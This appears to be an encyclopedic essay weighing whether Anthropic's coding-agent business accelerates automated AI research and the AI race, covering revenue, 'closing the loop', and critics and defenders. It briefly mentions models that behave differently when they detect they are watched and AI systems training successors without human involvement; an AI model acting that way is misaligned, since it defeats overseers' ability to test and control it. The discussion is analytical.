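# Whether Anthropic's bet on coding agents speeds up the automation of AI research

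## What Anthropic bet on, and what automated AI research means

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence (AI) company that makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI researchers, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, which is legally required to balance a stated public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its business grew largely through coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run, test and correct software over many steps with little human input. Anthropic released its own coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025.

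Building an AI model is largely a matter of writing and running software, so a system that is good at programming is also good at much of the work of building its successor. Critics of Anthropic argue that its bet on coding agents therefore speeds up the automation of AI research and intensifies a race between AI companies that Anthropic says it wants to steer towards safety. Defenders answer that code is easier to check than most other work, that income from coding agents pays for safety research, and that a careful company needs to be among the leaders to have any influence on the others. Others think the bet changes little, because rivals would have made the same one without Anthropic.

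### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot open files or run anything on its own, so a second program supplies tools for this. When the model outputs a request to read a file, change some lines or run a command, the second program carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model receives next.

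Suppose a developer reports that an online shop charges the wrong tax on refunded orders. The agent searches the code for the tax calculation and reads the relevant files. The model then writes a change, the wrapper applies it, and the agent runs the test suite, a set of small programs that check whether the software behaves correctly. One test fails and prints an error message with a line number. That message is added to the model's input without a person relaying it, along with everything that came before, and the model writes a second change. This repeats until the tests pass, the agent reaches a limit on time or cost, or it stops to ask the developer a question. Earlier programming assistants suggested the next few lines and left the developer to find out whether they worked.

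The same cycle makes programming well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. In one common version, the model attempts a single programming task, say, 16 times. A set of tests scores each attempt, so no person has to read them. If four attempts pass (score 1) and twelve fail (score 0), the average score is 0.25. Each passing attempt is 0.75 above the average and each failing one is 0.25 below it, and the procedure makes the steps in each attempt more or less probable in proportion to those differences. If all the attempts pass, or all fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so the trainer needs a large supply of tasks that the model can do some of the time. Such tasks can be drawn from the enormous amount of code that programmers have published together with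 its bugs, fixes and tests.

A verifiable task is one whose result a machine can check easily, as it can by running tests on a program. Much professional work is harder to check. An expert needs some hours to judge whether a legal argument is persuasive, and whether a research direction was worth pursuing may stay unclear for a year. Tests are imperfect too, because a program can pass a weak test without doing what its user needs. But they are reliable enough and easy enough to run that models should improve faster at programming than at most other skilled work, whichever company trains them.

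### The size of the bet

Anthropic bet on its models' coding skill before it had a coding product to sell. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, the company's early focus on training models for coding brought it to the front of the industry and attracted business customers. In May 2025, Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează*, which draws on Reuters, called code generation a key factor in the company's growth. Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $2 billion at the end of March and $3 billion at the end of May.

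Claude Code can explain little of that early rise, since it launched fully only in May (Anthropic, 2025). Most of the money came from other companies that paid to use Anthropic's models, and some of those companies sold coding tools themselves. Cursor, a direct competitor of Claude Code, was one of them, and its annualised revenue grew tenfold to $500 million between November 2024 and June 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025).

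Claude Code's revenue also grew quickly. The Decoder put its annual run rate above $200 million in July 2025, and Anthropic reported over $500 million that September. By early December the company claimed more than $1 billion, according to vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code*. It had also bought Bun, which develops a system for running JavaScript programs, partly to make Claude Code faster. InterCapital, an investment firm, says the run rate reached $2.5 billion in February 2026.

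Anthropic's prospectus now provides better company-wide figures than these announcements. Anthropic filed it with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November to add the third quarter. The first row of the table comes from Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*, and the last two come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The row for early 2026 is the nine-month total of $33.24 billion minus the two later quarters.

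| Quarter | Revenue | Four times that, as a yearly pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January–March 2025 | $0.38 billion | $1.5 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $19 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | $46 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $68 billion |

The right-hand column is calculated by multiplication and was not reported by Anthropic. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that the company left the run-rate entry blank in its October version. Companies usually base an announced run rate on their latest month, so during fast growth it will be higher than a quarter's average. The $2 billion run rate of late March 2025 is therefore compatible with the $1.5 billion in the first row.

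Revenue thus grew about 45-fold in six quarters. It more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, but growth slowed to just under 50% in the third, when Anthropic also returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The share sale in November still raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

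It is hard to tell how much of this revenue comes from coding. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which draws on a confidential version of the filing, breaks down 2025 revenue by billing method, with about $3.8 billion from customers who pay by usage and $789 million from subscriptions, and coding can fall under either. For Claude Code alone, a rough estimate is about 13% of revenue, based on its $2.5 billion run rate in February 2026 and Anthropic's $19 billion yearly pace that quarter. The same calculation for mid-2025, using $200 million for Claude Code in July and $3 billion for Anthropic in May, gives about 7%.

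Those percentages almost certainly understate Anthropic's bet on coding, because they leave out programmers who use Claude through Cursor or other tools. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* reports that spending is heavily concentrated in the biggest customers, and that the heaviest users within those customers are nearly always software engineers. A PitchBook analyst report (2026) puts Claude Code's share of enterprise coding at 54%, though such estimates vary with the survey used. It seems safe to say that coding is Anthropic's largest single source of income, but any percentage would be unreliable.

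### Why code came first

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and leads the team behind it, gave the most direct explanation of the bet in a podcast interview published as Lenny's Newsletter's *Head of Claude Code*. According to one written summary, *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, Anthropic has believed since its founding that models would become good at coding first, then at using tools, then at operating a computer as a person does. Cherny presented this order as a safety plan as well as a product plan, because at each step the company would learn how the new capability behaves and how to make it safer. By this account, Anthropic's staff used Claude Code for four to five months before its public release specifically to study the safety of agents.

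This account probably includes some hindsight. A second summary of the interview, also titled *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, describes the product as a solo hack that began with a one-month prototype, and says it has a plain text interface because that was the quickest thing for one person to build. Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic may have planned for models that write code but arrived by accident at the product that made the most money from them.

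Cherny's reason, as the summaries give it, is about safety and the order in which skills arrive, and doesn't mention speeding up AI research. By 2026, though, Anthropic was openly connecting coding agents to faster AI research. Fortune (2026) reported that when an interviewer asked Cherny about AI that improves itself, he described Claude Code as potentially "the first product that actually just takes off". The prospectus calls the process "closing the loop". Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) explains it as a cycle in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. It reports that Claude already takes part in experiments, generating and processing training data, automated evaluations and safety audits, and writing and reviewing code. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September. Anthropic credits the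 cycle with methods that let it train and run models on less computing power, and tells investors that this is one of its largest structural advantages.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted closing the loop as the core of Anthropic's business plan. He noted the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to close the loop.

A prospectus is partly a sales document, and a company that sells a coding agent has an obvious interest in showing the agent doing the company's own engineering. Still, it would be odd for Anthropic to tell investors that its business depends on faster AI research if it regarded the speed-up as a side effect. These statements establish Anthropic's strategy in 2026. They are much weaker evidence of why the founders first trained models for code, since the commercial appeal of programming and the ease of scoring it would have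 been sufficient reasons. The original motive hardly matters for the effects of the bet, but it matters more for predicting what Anthropic will do next, because a company that counts faster research among its main advantages has a reason to keep extending that advantage.

### Engineering, research and recursive self-improvement

"Automated AI research" means AI systems doing some or all of the engineering and research that people do to make new AI systems. Much of the disagreement about Anthropic comes from people having different degrees of automation in mind.

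Suppose, for example, that a team suspects more worked mathematics in the training data would improve a model's reasoning. The research begins with having that idea and deciding that it deserves scarce computing time more than the team's other ideas. The engineering is collecting and cleaning the text, changing the software that feeds data into training, running trials on small models, fixing runs that crash, and writing a program to measure the result. The remaining research is looking at a small improvement and judging whether it is real, whether it will hold in a model a hundred times larger, and what to try next.

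The long middle of that story is engineering, which consists mostly of verifiable tasks and closely fits the cycle of editing, running and correcting. The beginning and end are research in the narrower sense, and no test suite exists for them. Most of the tasks that Anthropic lists under closing the loop belong to the middle, although "experiments" could mean anything from launching a run that a person designed to designing it. The boundary between engineering and research also moves, because an agent that makes trials easier to run lets a team test five ideas where it once had to choose one. The team then no longer needs some of the judgement at the start.

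Recursive self-improvement is the end point of the trend. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. The company delegates a growing share of the work to AI, but the article says "We are not there yet" and that recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable". In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the same end point, in which each version of Claude could come from the version before it with no human involvement.

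Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) used "recursive self-improvement" more loosely, for any AI contribution that speeds up AI research and development. In that sense it has already begun, and an AI engineer's use of an ordinary coding agent would count. Yet the same article includes a forecast from Clark about the strict sense, a more than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. A reader could easily think that the forecast concerns something already under way. Mowshowitz's commentary on the prospectus could cause similar confusion. He treats closing the loop and recursive self-improvement as the same thing, but the tasks on Anthropic's list are all compatible with people choosing the goals and approving the results. Here recursive self-improvement always has the strict meaning.

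The distinction matters because partial automation can have large effects well before any recursive self-improvement. If AI systems do the engineering while people make the research judgements, research may still go faster, and the critics' worry applies. But that worry would be about pace, and would be weaker than the fear of a process that no longer needs people.

### The race to the top, and the critics' chain

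Anthropic has long argued that a company worried about AI can still justify building it by starting a "race to the top", which means competing in a way that pushes rivals to adopt better safety practices. The more familiar danger is that each company cuts its testing short for fear that another will release first. For Anthropic's strategy to work, its models have to be good enough that rivals notice how it operates, and those rivals have to copy its safety practices as well as its products. Success with coding agents helps meet the first condition but does not by itself lead rivals to copy the safety practices.

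The case against the bet has four links, and each depends on the one before.

1. **Selling coding agents improves coding skill.** Revenue pays for the computing power that training needs, and paying customers give the company a reason to spend it on programming.
2. **Coding skill speeds AI research.** Engineers at an AI company get more done with better agents, and the extra output turns into better models sooner, instead of waiting for computing time or for someone to decide what to try.
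3. **Faster research at one company speeds the frontier.** The frontier means the most capable models at a given time and the few companies that build them. A gain inside Anthropic has to produce models that move it, or spur competitors to move it.
4. **A faster frontier worsens the race.** Companies then have less time to test each model before the next one arrives, governments have less time to respond, and whoever slows down for safety loses more by it.

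Each link can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and effects can shrink from one link to the next. People often confuse uplift with acceleration. Uplift is how many times more a person or team produces with AI help than without it, which bears on the second link. Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in an earlier period, which bears on the third. In an invented example, engineers who write four times as much code might complete one and a half times as much research, and the frontier might then advance 10% faster than before. All the links would hold in that case, but the harm would be modest. If less of the effect were lost between links, the same uplift could be alarming.

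A defender of Anthropic can accept the first three links in the argument and reject the fourth, because they think faster progress with a careful company at the frontier is safer than slower progress without one. People who think the bet changes little tend to question the first and third links, because both depend on what OpenAI, Google and other companies would have built if Anthropic had focused on something other than code.

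## The case that the bet speeds up AI research and the race

Most profitable products help an AI company only by bringing in money. A model that answers customers' questions about late parcels or sorts medical records earns revenue that can buy more chips, but it does little else for AI development. A coding agent also earns money, but Anthropic's engineers use it to build the next model, which is then a better coding agent. Critics therefore see coding agents as closer to machine tools, which factories use to make more machine tools, than to other software products.

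In the critics' argument, that feedback causes the first two steps. Revenue adds to the feedback by paying for computing power, and the later steps extend the effect to rivals and their safety testing.

However, Anthropic's best-known critics have mostly written about the AI race in general. Raemon, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, discusses automated AI research but not coding agents as a product. Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at the AI Safety Camp programme, mentions coding agents in passing. Mikhail Samin mainly complains about broken promises and weak governance. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned of a race to self-improving AI without mentioning coding agents. The parts of the argument that are specific to code therefore depend less on these critics than on Anthropic's own prospectus, which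 includes a plan for "closing the loop".

### Inside the company

Paying customers give Anthropic a reason to train its models for code. One objection is that these customers aren't buying research skill. A retailer's programmers want changes to ordinary business software, whereas AI researchers need code that runs across thousands of chips and need to know which experiments are worth running. A model could improve a lot at the retailer's work and only a little at the researchers'.

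A critic can answer that an agent uses much the same skills on an online shop as on a training run. In both cases it has to read unfamiliar code, find out why a program crashed after six hours and check that its fix works. This seems right for the engineering part of AI research. It's less convincing for choosing experiments, because passing tests on business software gives a model little practice at that.

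When staff use each model to build the next, improvements in coding can shorten development repeatedly. Suppose a model takes twelve months to develop, with six months of engineering and six of waiting for training runs and deciding what to try. If the finished model halves the engineering time, the next one takes nine months. If each later model halves it again, the following two take seven and a half months and six and three-quarters. A company whose models instead became twice as good at customer service each time would still need twelve months for each one, apart from any time its extra income could save.

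A good objection is that the saving in this example shrinks with each round. Development always takes at least six months, however good the agent becomes, because the agent doesn't speed up the other half of the work. The loop would then fade out without anyone intervening, and critics would be mistaking a limited saving for a self-reinforcing process.

They reasonably reply that the other six months are not fixed. Some of the waiting is for runs that fail because of bugs, and researchers can replace some of their judgement with trials when trials take less work. Even if development could not take less than six months, cutting it almost in half would be a large change for anyone who has to test the models or write laws about them. How much of this has happened has to be measured, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found acceleration when it assessed Anthropic in November 2026.

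The objection to the revenue argument is that income from any successful product would pay for chips, not just income from code. Investors also backed AI companies generously before they had much income. And serving a popular coding agent uses computing power that could otherwise train new models.

Critics can accept all of that and still argue that money from code speeds up research more than money from other sources, because it goes to a company that already has the agents. Engineers with good agents can prepare more trials than they have chips to run, so computing power becomes the limit, and revenue pays for more chips. Anthropic has both the agents and the income from selling them. A company that sold only customer service software wouldn't have the agents, and one that kept its coding agent for internal use would miss out on the income. This combination seems to be the critics' strongest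 point about what happens inside the company, and it holds even if nobody at Anthropic intended it.

### From one company to its rivals

The argument applies to the whole industry only if Anthropic's success changes what other companies do. The best precedent critics offer is from before Anthropic existed and concerns its founders.

Ellen argued in 2025 that Anthropic's founders had been "moderate accelerationists" since their time at OpenAI, meaning that they sped up AI development while explaining each move as a way to make it safer. He draws heavily on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. According to Hao, Dario Amodei, who helped lead work on OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer. Researchers then considered a few dozen chips large-scale, and some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. In January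 2020, Amodei and others published a paper on "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance improves with more data, more computing power and a larger model. By Ellen's count, most of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote it.

Hao reports that Amodei planned to scale up as fast as possible but delay release, so that OpenAI could use its lead to work on safety. OpenAI instead began offering outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Researchers at Google and Meta asked their employers for the resources to build similar models, and DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, shifted more of its effort toward such models. Google's executives still declined to make a large push until more than two years later, when ChatGPT's success alarmed them.

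Google had invented the transformer, the design on which all these models depend, but it lacked evidence that the idea was worth the money. Similarly, every large AI company knew that models could write code, but Anthropic's revenue showed how much customers would pay for coding agents.

The usual objection is that rivals would have built coding agents anyway. Ellen rejects the same claim about GPT-3 because he knows of no other company that was then prepared to train on text at that scale. He guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later, and he thinks Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles.

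His history is good evidence that a single company can affect the pace, but it is a weaker guide to coding agents. Around 2019, almost nobody was willing to spend so much on an unproven method, so one determined team could make a large difference. By 2025, several well-funded companies were training language models, and all of them had a reason to train for coding because code is easy to score. The GPT-3 story can't establish whether rivals followed Anthropic.

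Ellen describes his case as deliberately one-sided. He acknowledges that others at OpenAI also directed the scaling, and he considers Anthropic's later conduct less harmful than its founders' earlier work. He writes that programmers came to prefer Claude Opus for large codebases after its release in March 2024, and that Cursor became Anthropic's largest customer. He suspects that if safety researchers had listed the projects to avoid a decade earlier, an agent that codes by itself would have been on the list. But he concedes that none of the releases he discusses was a major advance on what already existed, so they are poor evidence that Anthropic was advancing the frontier at the time.

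Anthropic could test its own models thoroughly and still cause OpenAI to test less by competing with it. Raemon points out that even a company with no interest in the risk of human extinction has ordinary reasons to delay a release, such as bugs and security holes. A serious competitor makes the company more willing to release anyway.

Defenders can object that competition also rewards testing. A business that lets an agent change its software will prefer a supplier whose agents don't delete files or leak passwords, and the hope for a race to the top rests partly on this preference. The critics' best answer is that customers reward only the safety they can see. Tests of whether a model could help build a weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it detects that it is being watched, mainly protect people who are not customers, so a company that shortens them may not lose any sales.

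One of Raemon's readers also pointed to a clause in the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy then in force. The policy is Anthropic's published rules on which safeguards it requires at each level of AI capability. The clause allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. This reasoning is sensible for one company on its own, but if every company adopted it, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

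### Raemon on racing without a lead

Raemon's March 2025 essay is more sympathetic to Anthropic than most criticism. He believes its leaders are sincerely trying to do good but disagrees with their picture of the world. By his account, they think "superalignment" (keeping AI systems far more capable than people reliably on people's side) is probably not very hard, and they worry more about authoritarian governments or rogue groups misusing AI. They therefore want Anthropic to stay at the frontier, where governments will listen to it, and to reach roughly human-level AI quickly to help with safety research. Once the West has a secure lead over China, they might slow down for a while.

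Raemon added a list of questions that underlie his disagreement with Anthropic. One is whether its work on automated AI research shortens timelines, meaning the time left before AI matches or exceeds people at most work. He answers "at least a little", but not by much. He thinks Amodei's work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic probably did shorten timelines significantly in the past, and that the remaining effect comes mostly from pressure on OpenAI to release sooner. He doubts that much of Anthropic's research leaks to competitors, because the company revealed little about reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) until OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had made such methods widely known.

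His estimate depends on how many other companies are trying to automate AI research. If only a few are, Anthropic is a large part of that race and does more harm by taking part. Raemon wrote the essay a month after the research preview of Claude Code and before most of the revenue growth that followed, so "at least a little" is not a judgement on the bet as it stands today.

Raemon is less worried about Anthropic speeding up the race than about it changing what competitors aim for and how they treat one another. Amodei had written that AI systems can help make smarter AI systems, so a temporary lead over China might become a durable advantage. Raemon thinks other governments and companies conclude from statements like this that whoever automates AI research first may stay ahead permanently. Some that had only wanted to make money from AI might then aim directly at the most powerful systems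 and treat one another as enemies. Few companies had that aim at the time, so each additional one made the prospect of such systems seem more real to everyone else.

If OpenAI and Google were already racing at full speed, Anthropic's presence might not shorten timelines at all, but it could still make an agreement to slow down harder to reach. That harm, though, comes largely from what Anthropic says about self-improving AI. The company could in principle sell the same coding agent and describe its aims differently, although that became harder once it had advertised closing the loop to investors. Raemon thinks a credible move away from racing would probably help, depending on how Anthropic went about it.

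Raemon's third doubt is whether Anthropic will be far enough ahead to automate research first and then slow down for safety. He considers it very unlikely that the company will have much of a lead, because so many others are heading in the same direction. One commenter, who was otherwise more sympathetic to Anthropic's approach, gave a median estimate of minus three months for the lead, which would put the company slightly behind. Raemon does believe Anthropic would stop at some level of danger. He worries about the period before that, when a model might be dangerous but the evidence is unclear, a rival is still training, and hundreds of Anthropic's own researchers have no other work to move to.

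A lead matters less if everyone slows down together, and Anthropic could reply that being at the frontier helps it arrange a joint slowdown. Raemon argues that the company isn't asking for enough. He thinks there is at least a 60% chance that superalignment is really hard, and he wants Anthropic to warn the world that a pause of ten years or more might be necessary. To him, racing would look unreasonable even if there were only a 15% chance that safety needs a pause of ten to thirty years. An Anthropic employee agreed that whether racing is reasonable would depend on that probability, but put it at about 5%.

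The sympathetic commenter disagreed that the figure mattered so much. He guessed, with very low confidence, that a well-timed one-year pause could cut the risk from about 40% to 20%, and thought one year was far easier to achieve than twenty. Raemon partly conceded, saying that his reasoning about the 15% was not very persuasive as stated. Raemon's point about the lead still holds, since even one year is a long time for a company to give up if its rivals are level with it.

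### Promises, governance and a resignation

Samin argued in November 2025 that nobody should count on Anthropic's leaders or board to slow the company down at the right moment. He begins by saying that Amodei gave at least two early backers, Dustin Moskovitz and the former FTX executive Nishad Singh, the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier. The writer Gwern recalled a similar conversation with Amodei in October 2022, from which he understood that Anthropic would build leading models for research but release only second-best ones. But in March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance on the frontier.

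Some Anthropic employees have said that holding back described the company's priorities at the time and was never a commitment. The published record fits either reading. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it did not wish to advance the rate of progress in AI capabilities, which is a strong statement of intent but not quite a promise. For the bet on code, the change in policy matters more than whether it broke a commitment. A company that released only second-best models would have struggled to win programmers from its competitors, so Anthropic could hardly have built its current business under that policy.

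Samin also doubts the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint a majority of Anthropic's board. He notes that an unpublished agreement with investors might prevent the directors they appoint from dismissing the chief executive, and he found no sign that one of those directors, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, is notably concerned about AI risk. People familiar with the leadership's thinking told him that the wording of the Responsible Scaling Policy had little to do with how the leaders make decisions. He adds that Anthropic sought investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although Amodei had acknowledged in a leaked memo that such investors could gain "soft power" over the company.

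Defenders of the trust answer that it reviews reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards before release, and that it is meant to be a backstop rather than to manage the company day to day. One reader objected to Samin's method, arguing that calling a company "untrustworthy" means little without a standard of comparison, and that people who run AI companies sometimes have good reasons to change their minds. Another thought Anthropic's leaders had been either dishonest or careless in predicting their own behaviour, but that it was probably good that they had pushed the frontier anyway. Samin gives much stronger evidence that Anthropic's early assurances did not last than that the world is worse off as a result.

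Samin thinks it is worse off partly because he gives little weight to who builds a dangerous system. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, he asks what good it does if Anthropic makes an AI that kills everyone slightly before OpenAI would have. He also flatly rejects the idea that such systems are coming whatever anyone does. His objection is strong if alignment is so hard that no company would succeed at it in time. If a company's care can change the outcome, it matters who builds such a system first, and the disagreement is again about the probabilities on which Raemon and Anthropic's staff differed.

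Coxon brought the argument about racing to a far larger audience. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage in which a language model first learns from a very large body of text. When he resigned on 8 September 2026, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing "straight to self-improving superintelligence". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

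Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Defenders of Anthropic's strategy would give the same reason for it, but Coxon called it a hubristic gamble that a private company had no business taking. He wanted US AI companies to agree on a slower pace, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

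His testimony supports the critics' account of the pressure to race, but it is useful mainly as a description of how people inside the company think. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pushing ahead. He left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he probably had no financial motive to exaggerate the company's importance, although he still held shares in OpenAI.

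Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, and within days the leaders of rival AI companies said it was time to slow down. The companies gave up little by making those statements. But if they do slow down, Anthropic will find it harder to justify racing on the grounds that no one else would behave responsibly.

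## The case that the bet serves safety

Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety*, its main justification for building frontier models, in March 2023, almost two years before it released Claude Code. The document therefore defends being at the frontier, not selling agents to programmers. A defense of the bet on code has to combine it with later writing by Dario Amodei and others. Together they give four independent arguments: safety research needs the income, a successful company can set norms, code is a good place to try out agents, and the agents can do safety research themselves.

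### Safety research needs frontier models, which need income

Anthropic started in 2023 from the premise that nobody knew how to make very powerful AI systems behave reliably, and that researchers would find out mainly by experimenting on real models. It conceded that this alone doesn't justify training the largest models, because smaller ones might in principle teach researchers enough, but it gave four reasons to think they would not. The most serious problems may appear only in models close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models; one is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from the large models themselves.

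The value of this research depends on how hard the problem is. If existing methods are nearly good enough, little depends on what Anthropic does. If the problem is hard but solvable, the company can find safe training methods and spread them, which is the strongest reason for having a careful company at the frontier. If the problem is essentially unsolvable, Anthropic wrote, its role is to collect the evidence and warn the world so that development stops. Anthropic would then have to argue publicly against the models that earn its income.

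Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but thought too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying models far behind the frontier. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, releasing it only after publicly available models had narrowed the gap. It also said models that write code were already making AI researchers more productive. Anthropic therefore knew about the feedback loop that worries its critics well before it sold a coding agent.

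*Core views* does not argue that safety research needs commercial income, so defenders have to supply that step themselves, which isn't difficult. Training costs rise as models grow, donors are unlikely to provide billions of dollars every year, and investors expect a return. Coding is probably Anthropic's largest source of income, so on this view it pays for access to frontier models.

Income also changes a company's incentives. Andy Matuschak objected in his published notes, *Anthropic*, that the 2023 text never discusses incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. A customer who buys a better coding agent is paying for capability, and any safety research is a by-product of the sale.

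Another objection is that safety researchers could study frontier models without working for a company that builds them. Amodei proposed a way to do this in September 2026. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) describes his plan to give outside evaluators such as METR desks at Anthropic, company computers and access similar to that of its internal risk teams. They could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Defenders can answer that a frontier company first has to exist and agree to this, and that evaluators can inspect a model but can't change how the company trains it. That answer seems right for research on training methods, but it is weaker for evidence of danger, because outsiders might collect it equally well and more people would believe them.

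The income argument holds only if Anthropic spends enough of its revenue from code on safety research, and that research produces results that nobody could have obtained from smaller models or through access to another company's models.

### A successful company can set norms

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a "middle way". He argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. The race to the top was meant to show that a company could build carefully and still succeed commercially. Commercial success therefore matters as an example to rivals as well as a source of research funding. If a careful company went bankrupt, its rivals would conclude that they couldn't afford to be careful.

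Matuschak had also asked why other companies would take notice of Anthropic's safety work. Amodei gave one answer in November 2026, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Recruits can have this influence only while Anthropic competes with its rivals for the same people, and few leading researchers would consider joining a company whose models were years out of date.

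Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but sees that it could mislead rivals. Candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may praise a practice they don't much care about, and rivals would then overestimate how much the practice helps with recruiting.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, said in a 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he thinks the company is managing to walk a "thin line" between racing to win and putting safety first. He hopes that a frontier company can develop safety measures cheap enough for others to adopt, try out policies that regulators could later require, and gather data on what advanced AI can do. Low cost matters because even a competitor that cares only about profit might copy a measure that costs almost nothing.

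One argument for the bet is that lawmakers will listen to a leading AI company when they might not listen to a campaign group. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Such laws are meant to make AI developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. He now wants legislators to require qualified outsiders to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, a government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic tells its investors that it is trying to build automated research, one of the capabilities these tests would cover.

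Amodei's experience with the Responsible Scaling Policy suggests another reason for a company to try rules on itself first. He writes that when Anthropic gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that matter little can take up 95% of the effort of complying, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. A company can then rewrite its voluntary policy, but a law is much harder to correct. Critics worry that the company can use the same freedom to weaken its promises.

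Mowshowitz has a more basic objection to the race to the top. He argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to lead on safety, and so encourages other companies to race on both. He thinks this is a bad exchange because even Anthropic's own standards are "woefully inadequate". He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. This weakens the case for trying to be first, although staying second would still require a lot of income.

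Showing that Anthropic sets norms requires evidence that rivals or legislators adopted its practices earlier or more thoroughly than they would have without Anthropic. For the bet to serve safety, those practices must also reduce the danger by more than Anthropic's competition increases it.

Anthropic's commitment to safety is harder to keep when it hurts the business. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, in a passage quoted by Lockwood, cites system cards as an example. These are the reports on risks that Anthropic publishes with each model. They often run to hundreds of pages and take effort that the company could have spent on commercial advantage. Such sacrifices are real, but a company growing this fast can bear them. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*,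 published in November 2025 shortly before he joined the company, Joe Carlsmith was wary of relying on Anthropic to do the right thing when the commercial cost would be large, and especially when it would be crippling.

### Code as a first field for agents

Developers can log every command a coding agent runs, and they can often find its mistakes by running the program. If AI systems are going to act on their own, software looks like a sensible place to start.

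Anthropic's texts come close to making this argument. Boris Cherny's safety reason for starting with code concerned the order in which skills arrive, not how easily people can check them. *When AI builds itself* describes agents whose work is tested against fixed correctness checks. It also describes an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Anthropic estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The article presents this as evidence of what Claude can do and how Anthropic's engineers now work, not as a reason for choosing code.

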